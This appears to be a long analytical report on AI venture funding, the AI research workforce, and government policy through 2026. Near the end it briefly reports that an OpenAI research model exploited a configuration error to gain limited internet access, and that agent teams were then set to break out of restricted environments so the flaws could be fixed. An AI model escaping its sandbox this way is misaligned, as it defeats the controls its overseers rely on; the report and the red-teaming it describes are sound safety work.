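The timing of one company's funding round can determine whether a quarter looks like a boom. In the second quarter, Anthropic raised another $65 billion, about 29% of the $227.4 billion that KPMG (2026) counted worldwide. No round came close to that size in the third quarter, and KPMG's total fell to $170.9 billion, according to *KPMG*, an article in the Greek outlet newmoney.

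AI companies outside the four largest rounds raised about $49 billion in the first quarter, according to Crunchbase figures, and the equivalent figure for the third quarter was about $80 billion. National Law Review's *Q3 2026* reports from the same data that a record 27 companies raised at least $1 billion each, and that the largest rounds were worth $5 billion. AI funding had become less concentrated, although 27 companies taking a third of all venture capital is still extreme concentration by any earlier standard.

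CB Insights figures for the first nine months of 2026, reported by Kommersant, also show a large increase in AI funding. OpenAI and Anthropic account for much of the increase, but it would have been large without them. OpenAI raised $132 billion and Anthropic $95 billion, together about a third of all venture capital and 46% of AI funding. Other AI companies raised nearly $270 billion, which was 57% of the remaining venture capital and about 50% more than the whole AI sector, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had raised in the same months of 2025.

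In the United States, AI startups accounted for about 43% of deals in both 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to PitchBook-NVCA. Their share of the money invested rose by 20 percentage points over the same period because a few of them raised much more.

### Fewer deals, or just larger ones

The number of deals appears to be falling worldwide, as many reports on the boom say. According to Rzeczpospolita, WIPO counted 43,500 deals in 2025, down from a peak of almost 59,000 after four yearly falls in a row. CB Insights found that deals fell 18% in the first nine months of 2026 and AI deals fell 21%. Late reporting could explain part of the 2026 drop but hardly the four years of decline before it.

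The American evidence is mixed. PitchBook-NVCA counted 9,646 deals in the first half of 2026, including an estimate of deals not yet disclosed. That is a faster pace than in 2025, which had 16,348 deals in all, and close to the 2021 record. Help Net Security's *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (2026) cites a narrower count by the investment firm DataTribe, which excludes the latest-stage deals. DataTribe found about 4,700 deals in nine months, little more than half the 2021 number, though its count has grown since 2024.

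Small rounds have lost share, but the amount invested in them has held roughly steady. American rounds below $100 million took 43.8% of venture dollars in 2024 (about $94 billion), 33.1% in 2025 (about $106 billion) and 12.5% in the first half of 2026 (about $51 billion in six months). The typical startup is therefore competing for roughly as much money as before, while the growth has gone to rounds too large for it to raise.

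### Whether the rounds are as large as they look

Companies announce a funding round as one figure, but the cash may arrive over a long period. PitchBook and the NVCA report that many of the largest rounds come in instalments or include money that investors had already promised. Anthropic's $65 billion round included $15 billion of earlier commitments, so the headline figure was 30% higher than the new money.

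This makes little difference to AI's share. Even if the American total for the first half of 2026 included all of that $15 billion, removing it would lower the share by only about half a percentage point. The timing matters more. If a company receives $100 billion over four years, the records may put the whole amount in one quarter, while the company's spending rises gradually. Anyone who compared quarterly funding with the release dates of new models would therefore be using the dates when money was promised rather than when it was spent.

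Broad use of the AI label may also inflate the funding totals. PitchBook-NVCA list the fields that each of 15 highly valued private companies works in, and 13 of the companies are labeled "AI and machine learning", including the payments company Stripe and Polymarket, where people bet on future events. Both may use a lot of AI, but money invested in them does little to improve frontier models. The effect on total funding is limited because the giant rounds went to OpenAI and Anthropic, which are clearly AI companies. The label distorts the number of AI deals much more, because a deal with a betting site counts as much as one with a frontier developer.

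Valuations can also give a false impression of how much money is moving. Investors valued Anthropic at $350 billion in one round and $900 billion three months later, before adding the new money. The extra $550 billion was a rise in the estimated value of existing shares and gave the company no money to spend. A higher valuation does help a company raise money, because it can sell a smaller share of itself for the same amount. But the highest price in a round can mislead, because some investors in the same round pay less, as PitchBook-NVCA points out.

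The OECD's venture totals include investments by corporations, some of which also sell products to the startups they invest in. Suppose a chip maker buys $10 billion of shares in an AI developer, which spends the whole amount on the chip maker's products. The venture data would show $10 billion of investment and the chip maker would report $10 billion of sales, although no money came from an outside investor or customer.

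Critics call such deals circular, and they are right that the sales are weak evidence of demand. But the developer still gets $10 billion worth of chips, which add to AI companies' computing power however the developer paid for them. The deal also ties the two companies' risks together. If the developer fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and a customer, and it may have built factories to meet demand that it financed itself.

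Venture totals leave out the money that companies borrow to build data centres, so they miss the computing power it buys. Borrowers also have to make repayments even if revenue disappoints, while shareholders can wait for a return.

AI's share of venture capital could fall in the coming years even if investors stay just as interested in AI, because money that companies raise on the stock market does not count as venture capital. SpaceX, which has acquired xAI, raised $75 billion by listing its shares, and Anthropic and OpenAI have filed confidentially to list theirs.

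### What the money buys

Investors have put a growing share of AI funding into computing infrastructure. According to the OECD, AI companies in infrastructure and hosting raised $47.4 billion in 2024 and $109.3 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure was 42% of all AI venture capital that year, more than any other industry received. The two years together make up over 60% of what these companies have raised since 2012.

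These categories describe what a company does, so they are only a rough guide to what it buys. An infrastructure company also pays salaries, and a model developer may spend most of its money renting computers.

Later deals suggest that the shift continued. In the third quarter of 2026, the data-centre developer Crusoe raised $3.9 billion and the data-centre operator Nscale raised $2.4 billion. Drawing on KPMG's report, the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 says in *全球創投單季投資1,709億美元 AI資金從模型流向算力、能源* that AI investment has widened from models and platforms to include computing power, data centres, chips and energy.

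Money for infrastructure takes time to turn into computing power, and the price of that computing power can change. Developers must find electricity, and PitchBook-NVCA describe slow permits, queues for grid connections and too few transmission lines. Investors now look closely at how soon a project can get power. J.P. Morgan's commentary in the same report also describes longer delivery times and a supply shock in several commodities, including helium, which chip makers use. It mentions proposed American tariffs of at least 10% on imports from major trading partners, at a time when AI companies are buying large numbers of chips and servers.

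If a company doubles its spending while the prices of chips, power and buildings rise by 25%, it gets 60% more of them. Some of the new money goes to salaries, because researchers who can work on frontier models are scarce and cluster around San Francisco. Companies also spend part of it on running existing models for their users.

But the price of computation has been falling, which helps explain why funding and training compute can grow at very different rates. Cunningham and colleagues cite four- to fivefold yearly growth in the compute used for the largest training runs, which amounts to between 256-fold and 625-fold growth from 2021 to 2025. Yearly venture funding for AI worldwide was almost the same in 2025 as in 2021.

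Cheaper computation explains only part of the large gap between growth in venture capital and growth in training compute. Developers also concentrated more money on fewer models, and companies such as Google paid for training from their own revenue. Most of the AI startups in the 2021 total never trained a frontier model. Trends in venture capital are therefore a very poor proxy for trends in training compute.

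### Whether the boom is a bubble

Investors overpay in a bubble because they expect prices to keep rising, and prices fall sharply when that expectation fails. *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half* (Dina, 2026) reports that shares in companies that last raised money in 2021, during the last venture boom, now trade at a 59.1% discount.

American startup valuations in 2026 were above their 2021 highs at every stage of funding, and AI companies were the most expensive. At the latest funding stages, according to the PitchBook-NVCA report, the median AI company was worth $4.25 billion before new investment, compared with $644 million for the median company outside AI. The report warns that investors have tied so much of the market to AI that disappointing growth there could cause a broad correction. It adds that even if AI succeeds, most of the returns will go to a few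 winners, leaving many investments made at high prices at risk.

The main reply is that this boom has a different cause. In 2021, low interest rates and plentiful cash raised prices across the market. In 2026, rates were much higher, and investors were paying for the fast revenue growth they expected from AI companies. They can check those expectations against actual revenue, whereas cheap money in 2021 supported almost any business plan. The expectations may still be wrong, and the OECD warns that AI has been through earlier waves of enthusiasm and funding.

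Both sides are arguing about returns, which are separate from technical progress. Investors could lose most of their money on data centres that developers keep using to train better models.

A crash would still affect future progress because the largest developers depend on new investment to keep increasing their compute. American venture funding for AI fell by 42% between 2021 and 2023, when the sector was much smaller. A similar percentage fall from the 2026 level would remove far more money, and companies with loans to repay would be less able to wait for a recovery. Chips and buildings that companies had already paid for would remain, so growth in compute would probably slow before total compute began to shrink.

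## Workforce records of AI researchers and their employers

Chips and data centres improve AI models only if researchers know how to use them. In the idea production function, *L* is the number of researchers. There is no register of AI researchers, so analysts estimate their number from papers, degrees, job advertisements, online profiles and company filings.

### Ways of counting AI researchers

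The longest data series count publications. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of AI statistics, finds that AI publications rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024, or about 9% a year. The count covers English-language work that software has classified as AI, so a paper on a routine use of image recognition counts as much as one on a new way to train language models.

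Papers at leading conferences are a narrower measure, and their number has grown faster. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) counted 1,206 papers at five such conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, growth of about 26% a year. One of the five did not take place in 2014, so the underlying growth was a little slower. Organisers choose how many papers to accept, so the count partly reflects the size of their programmes. Submissions track researchers' effort more closely, but a paper rejected by one conference and sent to another is counted twice.

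Counts of people vary even more. NeurIPS, one of the five conferences, accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors in 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026). Stanford HAI uses a broader list, from the data firm Zeki, that includes inventors and people who release models or datasets. That list has 220,520 people in the United States alone.

Counts of AI doctorates also depend on definitions. In a Computing Research Association survey reproduced by Stanford HAI, 442 new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took jobs in companies, universities or government in 2024. American universities awarded about 6,000 doctorates that year in "AI software-related" subjects, a category that includes applied mathematics. Both counts leave out researchers without a doctorate, and only 42% of the Americans on Zeki's list have one.

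Job advertisements show whom employers want, but not whether they found anyone. Online profiles can include people who never publish, but the profiles depend on how people describe their own work. *Ten Years after ImageNet* (2022) cites a Tufts University study in which the five largest AI employers in the United States had a median of about 18,000 AI staff, while the next 19 had a median of 2,400. Many of those people probably built or maintained products. Company headcounts are broader still, since they include lawyers and sales staff.

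The most serious gap is unpublished work inside companies. Companies produced 11.5% of AI publications in 2024, according to Stanford HAI, but they made 87 of the 95 models from 2025 that Epoch AI lists as notable. Universities working alone made one. Publication counts therefore mostly describe people who do not build frontier models.

### More people in the field

A larger field can test more ideas at once, and each published result saves other researchers some work. Coakley and colleagues found that the share of experimental papers providing both code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. They estimate that the number of papers another team could reproduce rose from about 305 to 7,265, faster than the total number of papers. However, the estimate relies on success rates from an earlier study that tried to reproduce only 22 papers in the two relevant groups.

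More researchers also duplicate more work, and a field can grow without making more major discoveries. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) summarises work by Li and colleagues (2025) on 41 million papers from across science. They call a paper disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without citing the earlier work it built on. The share of papers that were disruptive fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. If AI follows this pattern, ten times as many papers will not bring ten times as many breakthroughs. But AI models also improve through many small changes to existing methods, which this measure would largely miss.

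In the standard theory, lasting acceleration requires research effort to grow ever faster. The broadest count, of AI publications, shows no sign of this. Publications grew by 6.3% in 2024, below their average growth rate since 2013. The evidence on the supply of graduates is mixed. American master's degrees in AI software subjects rose 82% between 2022 and 2024, but enrolment in computer science at four-year universities then fell 11% in a year.

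### From universities to companies

AI researchers have been moving from universities to companies for a long time. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) cites a study of North American publications which found that the researchers behind 19% of AI citations moved to industry between 2000 and 2018. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson concluded in *Science* in 2023 that companies increasingly dominated AI research. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) reports that they used about 115,000 papers by 220,000 authors.

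*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) gives several reasons for the companies' growing role. Modern methods need data and computing systems that companies already own and cannot easily share. Companies also attracted researchers by letting them do basic research and publish the results.

Since 2022, universities have taken most of the growth in new doctorates. The table uses the Computing Research Association's figures.

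| Year | New AI PhDs entering companies | Entering universities | Companies' share, including government jobs in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 49% |
| 2014 | 85 | 43 | 63% |
| 2018 | 162 | 73 | 68% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 77% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 72% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 65% |

Stanford HAI argues that these figures challenge the idea of a "brain drain" from universities. They show that the share of new PhDs going to companies has stopped rising. But they cover only first jobs in two countries, so they don't count professors who leave for companies later in their careers.

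Companies' share of published research has also fallen. Coakley and colleagues find that the share of conference papers with at least one company author peaked between 2018 and 2021. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the share of papers with industry funding has fallen 14% since 2020, although other researchers engaged with those papers more. In Stanford HAI's list of the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year, the number of company papers fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. The 2024 count seems to exclude papers written jointly with universities, because Google alone contributed to seven papers on that year's list.

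Staff numbers at the leading AI companies grew during these years, so a shortage of researchers is an unlikely explanation. The companies may have kept more results to themselves or moved people from publishable research to products. University research may also have grown faster.

### Whether the move to companies speeds up research

The best argument that employing researchers at companies speeds up AI progress is access to compute. A researcher with a promising training method can test it on a large model at a company, while a university may be able to afford only a small one. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity* summarises a study by Liang and colleagues (2024), who found that papers from company teams were more likely to be disruptive and highly cited, and that these teams proposed more record-setting models.

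*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* reports that Jurowetzki and colleagues (2025) followed the careers of 143,000 AI researchers, using 1.7 million papers from 2000 to 2021. They found that the longer researchers spent in industry, the less cited, disruptive and novel their papers became.

Both results could be correct. *Ten Hard Problems* notes that researchers with more impact were more likely to move, so company teams may publish strong papers because they hired strong people. Following the same person before and after a move partly avoids this problem, but if a company keeps its best results secret, that person's published work will look worse even if their actual work improves. The data also stop in 2021, before ChatGPT.

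*Exploring Novelty Differences between Industry and Academia* (2026) finds more novelty in university output than in industry output, especially in patents. Collaboration between the two sectors made patents more novel but had little effect on the novelty of papers. Novelty is not the same as progress, though, because a company may produce the best model in the world by making a known method work at a much larger scale and still score poorly for novelty.

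Secrecy could slow the field even when it helps one company, because two companies that hide the same discovery from each other both have to pay for the research behind it. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and made the code open source for four. The most capable models have thus become more closed, even though published research has become more open. Company papers now document their methods well, and Coakley and colleagues suggest one reason may be that companies publish mainly what no longer gives them an advantage.

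Another concern is that companies pursue fewer lines of enquiry. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) argues that they favour technologies they can deploy soon and sell in many markets, and that competitors tend to copy each other. It cites work on the "compute divide" between well-funded institutions and the rest, and Google's dismissal of two ethics researchers after a dispute over a critical paper. These examples are evidence of unequal resources and commercial pressure, but they do not measure how many approaches researchers have abandoned. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers* finds that industry-funded papers are more insular and rely more on recent work, which is some indirect evidence of narrowing.

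A narrower field could still progress faster for several years if most researchers chose a productive approach. Progress would slow later if that approach stopped working and few people had developed an alternative.

Universities also train the next generation, so losing professors could reduce the supply of researchers years later. According to Stanford HAI, computing departments in the United States and Canada had about 6,700 teaching and research staff in the 2024–25 academic year and expected about 7,500 two years later, which does not suggest a general shortage. But the total could grow even if departments lost the few professors who know how to supervise frontier research.

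### A few companies and the best-known researchers

Famous researchers can move to a few companies, as in Meta's 2025 recruitment drive, while the total number of researchers in industry stays the same.

Public records are a poor measure of where the best AI researchers work. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba made 42 of the 95 notable models of 2025, but a company's model count doesn't measure how many of the best researchers it employs. In the Carnegie Endowment's ranking of institutions by their NeurIPS authors, Google came first in 2022 and Peking University in 2025. Google may have lost researchers, published less of their work, or grown more slowly than Chinese universities.

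Such moves could speed up progress by matching researchers with employers where their skills are more useful. Someone unusually good at choosing experiments can save a company more when each experiment costs $10 million than when it costs $10,000. Strong researchers may also learn from each other when they share an office and can discuss unpublished results.

However, when a researcher moves between two companies with similar resources, the field as a whole gains little. The first company loses roughly what the second gains, and the researcher spends time learning new systems. Counting the gains at the hiring companies without subtracting the losses elsewhere would overstate the effect on the field. The studies of novelty above can't show how large the net effect is, because they compare companies with universities.

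### Moves between countries

Stanford HAI and the Carnegie Endowment seem to disagree about migration to the United States. Stanford HAI, using Zeki's data, reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen 89% since 2017, including an 80% fall in the last year. Arrivals still exceeded departures in 2025, but by much less than in 2022. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the United States gained a net 2,145 researchers in 2025.

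The two figures measure different things. The Carnegie Endowment sampled about 10,000 NeurIPS authors and compared where they took their first degrees with where they now work. Of these, 34% work in the United States but only 13% studied there as undergraduates, a gap of roughly 2,100 people. Many of them could have moved a decade ago, so the United States can have many foreign researchers while attracting far fewer new ones. Zeki's data also leave out talent in China, the largest source of NeurIPS authors.

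The share of NeurIPS authors working in China rose from 27% in 2022 to 41% in 2025, while the share working in the United States fell from 46% to 34%. Among researchers who took their first degrees in China, the share working there rose from 57% to 69%. The Carnegie Endowment attributes this to more AI jobs in China and tighter American visa rules.

Migration affects world AI progress mainly by matching researchers with resources. It does not change the number of researchers in the world, but a researcher who moves to a country with more compute may achieve more. If China's companies and universities offer similar resources, world progress slows little when researchers stay there, even though American companies have fewer people to hire.

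### What high pay shows

Anthropic published detailed accounts in 2026 because it planned to sell shares to the public. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), Anthropic spent $3.15 billion on personnel in the first half of the year, 486% more than a year earlier. Doubled to cover a full year and divided by the 5,300 people it employed in September, that is about $1.2 million per person. The true average was probably higher, since Anthropic had fewer employees earlier in the year. Researchers' pay may differ a lot from this average, which covers all staff.

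Most of the increase came from payments in shares, which rose by $1.9 billion, while cash pay rose by $510 million. Anthropic attributes both increases to hiring, but hiring can explain only part of them. Its staff grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, or about 2.7-fold a year. If that growth was steady, the personnel cost per employee roughly doubled. The steep rise in Anthropic's valuation probably contributed, because the same number of shares counts as a larger expense when the company is worth more.

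High pay is good evidence that suitable people are scarce but weak evidence of fast progress, because a researcher's value also depends on how much compute they can influence. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use of its models in the first half of 2026. Someone who made that compute 1% more productive would have saved about $59 million in six months, compared with about $12 million a year earlier. Because the same improvement became about five times as valuable, pay could rise sharply even while discoveries became rarer.

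Higher pay could draw more people into AI research, but training them takes years. Anthropic alone added about 4,400 employees in 21 months, while only 288 new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada entered industry in 2024. Most of Anthropic's recruits must therefore have come from elsewhere, including other companies and other kinds of work.

### Headcount compared with compute

The leading companies have grown much faster than the research field, though not as fast as their spending on compute.

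| Measure | Period | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| AI publications | 2013–2024 | 9% |
| New AI PhDs in the United States and Canada | 2022–2024 | 10% |
| Papers at five leading conferences | 2014–2024 | 26% |
| Anthropic's employees | End of 2024 to September 2026 | 2.7-fold |
| World AI computing capacity | Since 2022 | 3.3-fold |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | First half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | 3.8-fold |
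| Its spending on compute for training, research and internal use (estimate) | First half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | 4.9-fold |

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Anthropic's total spending on compute rose from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion. Its spending on compute for research and internal use grew about 1.8 times as fast as its staff. If compute also became cheaper, the amount of compute per employee rose more than spending per employee did.

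Anthropic's spending on people grew faster than its spending on compute. For every dollar of personnel costs, it spent about $4.30 on compute in the first half of 2025 and $2.80 a year later. By Whitfill and Wu's reasoning, this suggests that researchers and compute are complements. The evidence is weak, because Anthropic says it could not get as much compute as its customers wanted, and the rise in its share price inflated its personnel costs.

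The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount in 2026* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 people in March to 8,000 by the end of the year. The planned jobs included sales and product development as well as research, so research staff may have grown at a different rate.

Staff growth this fast cannot continue for long. If Anthropic kept growing 2.7-fold a year, it would employ about 38,000 people by September 2028, more than the number of authors at NeurIPS in 2025. A few companies can grow much faster than the field by hiring from the rest of it, but only until they run out of experienced researchers to hire. They would then have to train more people, hire less experienced ones, or use AI agents as researchers.

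## Policy records of government attention and spending on AI

Governments affect how many researchers, chips and data centres AI companies can get by funding research, issuing visas, controlling exports and deciding who may build or connect to the power grid. Analysts measure this involvement by counting laws, regulations, strategies, public bodies and legislators' mentions of AI, and by adding up budgets. These records can show how much attention AI receives, but not whether a policy speeds up or slows down development, which depends on its content.

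### Counts of laws and mentions

Most of the counts below come from Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), the policy chapter of the AI Index. The rest come from the 2025 edition.

| Count | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses at US congressional hearings on AI | 18 | 131 | | 102 |
| US federal regulations on AI | | 25 | 59 | 58 |
| AI laws passed by US states | | 49 | 131 | 150 |
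| Mentions of AI in legislatures, 75 countries | | 1,557 | 1,889 | |

American policymakers' attention to AI jumped in 2023 and 2024 and then levelled off. The number of new state AI laws rose 167% in 2024 but only 15% in 2025, and the number of federal AI regulations hardly changed. Stanford HAI links the earlier jump in witnesses to the spread of generative AI tools from late 2022.

The United States passed 25 national AI laws between 2016 and 2025, the most of any G20 country. South Korea passed 17, France and Japan 10 each, Italy nine and the United Kingdom six. China and Argentina passed one each. But China also regulates AI through agency rules, which a count of laws can miss. For example, it completed labelling requirements for AI-generated content in March 2025.

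According to Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026), the G20 count uses software to search legislative websites for terms such as "machine learning", and AI tools and people then check the results. Each law counts once, regardless of its importance or how many AI provisions it contains.

Such counts also combine rules that promote AI development with rules that restrict it. In 2025, American federal regulations included an order to speed up the building of data centres on federal land, another that replaced the Biden administration's safety policy, and a rule on chip exports that the Trump administration withdrew four months later. The first two push towards faster development and the third would have restricted it, but each counts equally. Mentions are even weaker evidence, because a legislator who wants to ban AI counts the same as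 one who wants to subsidise it.

Many of the laws have little to do with building models. The federal Take It Down Act deals with intimate images shared without consent, and a Utah law covers mental health chatbots. Legislators also weaken or postpone laws. Colorado delayed parts of its law on algorithmic discrimination until mid-2026, and Texas removed most duties on private companies from its AI act before passing it.

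Records of national strategies and new AI safety institutes are also limited evidence of government action. Stanford HAI warns that its record of national strategies shows what governments intend, not what they have done. The United States and the United Kingdom launched the first AI safety institutes in November 2023. In May 2024, governments pledged more in nine other places, including Japan, Canada and the European Union. The number of institutes does not show their staff, budgets or powers.

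### Public budgets compared with private money

Budgets are better evidence because they can be compared with what companies spend. The table compares American public spending on AI, calculated from Stanford HAI's cumulative totals, with PitchBook-NVCA's venture capital figures.

| Year | US public spending on AI | Growth on the year before | US venture capital for AI | Public spending as a share of venture capital |
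|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $1.24bn | | $49.8bn | 2.5% |
| 2021 | $2.44bn | 97% | $121.2bn | 2.0% |
| 2022 | $4.00bn | 64% | $84.1bn | 4.8% |
| 2023 | $4.87bn | 22% | $70.6bn | 6.9% |
| 2024 | $5.85bn | 20% | $115.8bn | 5.1% |

Public spending rose every year, but its growth rate fell from 97% to 20%. Even in 2023, when venture funding was low, public spending was less than 7% of the private figure. The share would be smaller if the private figure included large technology companies' spending on data centres. Stanford HAI puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in 2025. If public spending grew by another 20% that year, it would have reached about $7 billion, or 2.5% of private investment.

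If the American government had doubled its AI spending in 2024, public and venture money together would have risen by about 5%. If developers had used all the extra money for training, and training compute had also risen by 5%, the one-time gain would have equaled about 11 days of growth at a fivefold annual rate.

Only part of the actual budget supports general AI research. In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services provided 42% of AI grants and the National Science Foundation 38%, or about $1.9 billion. The Department of Defense accounted for 74% of the $810 million in contracts and similar agreements. However, public grants help universities train researchers companies later hire, so the grants' long-term effect may be larger than their share of the money suggests.

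European governments spend less, but their spending has been rising faster. They signed AI contracts worth about $400 million in 2022, $680 million in 2023 and $1.25 billion in 2024. The United Kingdom accounted for $454 million of the 2024 total and Germany for $207 million. These figures exclude grants. Many are maximum contract values, so actual spending on those contracts may be lower.

Governments announce much larger sums than these. The previous edition of Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* lists $117 billion for AI infrastructure in France, a $100 billion Saudi programme and a $47.5 billion Chinese fund for chip production. The French pledge is about 370 times the $320 million in AI contracts that French public bodies signed between 2013 and 2024. Such announcements can cover many years and include private money. If China spread its fund over ten years, it would spend about as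 much each year as the American government spent on AI in 2023.

Governments have also paid for computing centres. By 2025, China had 85 AI supercomputers with full or partial state backing, Europe and Central Asia had 44, up from three in 2018, and North America had 41. These counts do not account for the size of each machine, and private companies still own most of the world's large-scale AI computing capacity.

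### Which policies speed up development and which slow it down

Research grants, public computing centres, government contracts and fast permits for power and data centres tend to speed up AI development. Light regulation does too, if it removes a rule that would have slowed developers down. In December 2025, the White House told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and tied some federal funding to whether states avoided conflicting laws. It had already cancelled Biden's 2023 order, which required reports on advanced models. Ending that requirement probably saved developers little time, since they could write the reports while training continued.

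Audits, licensing, binding safety duties and limits on construction tend to slow AI progress, though many existing safety duties are mild. Since August 2025, the European Union has required developers of general-purpose models to disclose information about them, and to assess and reduce risks from the most powerful ones. California requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents. Neither law caps how much compute a company may use. These laws would slow progress mainly if a developer had to delay a model to comply.

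Export controls slow some developers and can help others. On 16 November 2026, the American government announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, sellers now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, but companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a local competitor.

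The effect of blocked chip sales on the worldwide pace of AI progress depends on supply. If chip makers can sell everything they produce, the chips go to another buyer and total compute stays the same. Progress at the frontier could speed up if that buyer is a leading developer and the blocked one was weaker. Retaliation could reduce supply, though. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China threatened countermeasures, and that its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to end in late November.

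### How long a decision takes to reach a training run

The Texas freeze on data centres shows why the stage at which a policy acts matters. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* describes two separate pauses. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres that wanted to join the grid. The grid operator, ERCOT, stopped its first group study of large power users the same day. It also stopped letting data centres of 75 megawatts or more switch on their grid connections. On 21 September, Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits as well.

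The permit pause ended after eight weeks, on 16 November. As of 28 November, National Law Review had found no sign that the grid pause had ended. ERCOT was due to report on 10 December, and regulators planned to discuss its findings a week later. If the grid pause lasts until that meeting, it will have run for four and a half months. It may then be extended or replaced, because Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*, she promised an immediate moratorium until legislators pass stricter rules.

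The freeze delayed less than the size of the queue suggests. Companies had asked for more than 474 gigawatts of power, about five times the Texas grid's record demand. In September, ERCOT gave provisional top-tier status to projects totalling 66 gigawatts and excluded 302 gigawatts from its first study. The chair of the state's utility commission had already said that much of the demand would never arrive.

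Some large projects also continued. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) reports that by 10 September Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings at its Abilene campus, which is part of OpenAI's Stargate project. Epoch AI estimates that the last two buildings began operating around 1 November, although Oracle has not confirmed this. Companies that build their own power plants can avoid the grid pause.

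The table shows roughly when different decisions could first affect a new model. The dates are based on assumed times of three months to install chips, six months to train and test a model, and two years to build a data centre. The date for the federal land plan includes another year to choose a site and agree a lease.

| Decision | Stage at which it acts | First new model affected |
|---|---|---|
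| Texas grid pause, August 2026 | Connecting a finished data centre | May 2027 |
| Chip export rule, November 2026 | Delivering chips | August 2027 |
| Plan to put data centres on federal land, January 2025 | Choosing a site | October 2028 |
| Texas grid pause, August 2026 | Approving a data centre not yet built | May 2029 |

Governments can therefore stop a nearly complete project much faster than they can help a company start one. Actual delays will vary, because a short grid pause adds no delay if the site is still waiting for its chips, and a company can often train its model somewhere else.

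Even a real shortage of compute can have only a modest effect. If a developer whose compute normally grows fivefold a year trains a model with 10% less than planned, the model will be about 24 days behind schedule. A moratorium lasting several years in several states would matter far more, because developers depend on continued growth in compute.

### The 2026 pauses and calls for a slower pace

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown in the development of advanced AI, citing safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk endorsed the idea, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). President Trump rejected it, arguing that the United States could not let China take the lead.

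OpenAI briefly stopped training its most capable models that month, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it had stopped both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models.

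Such a pause affects training immediately, but 11 days is only 3% of a year. It may have delayed research by less than that, since researchers could prepare experiments while the computers were idle. The safety gain is also uncertain. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs.

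On 29 September, the White House and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to an accord on what Trump calls "super intelligence". The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president presented it as a way to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

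The signatories met officials on 3 December to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. None of these commitments limits how fast a company may develop models, but an audit could still slow a company that found a serious problem and chose to fix it before continuing.

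The United States and China also agreed in September to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differ mainly in whether they call the technology "super intelligence" or "AI". In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

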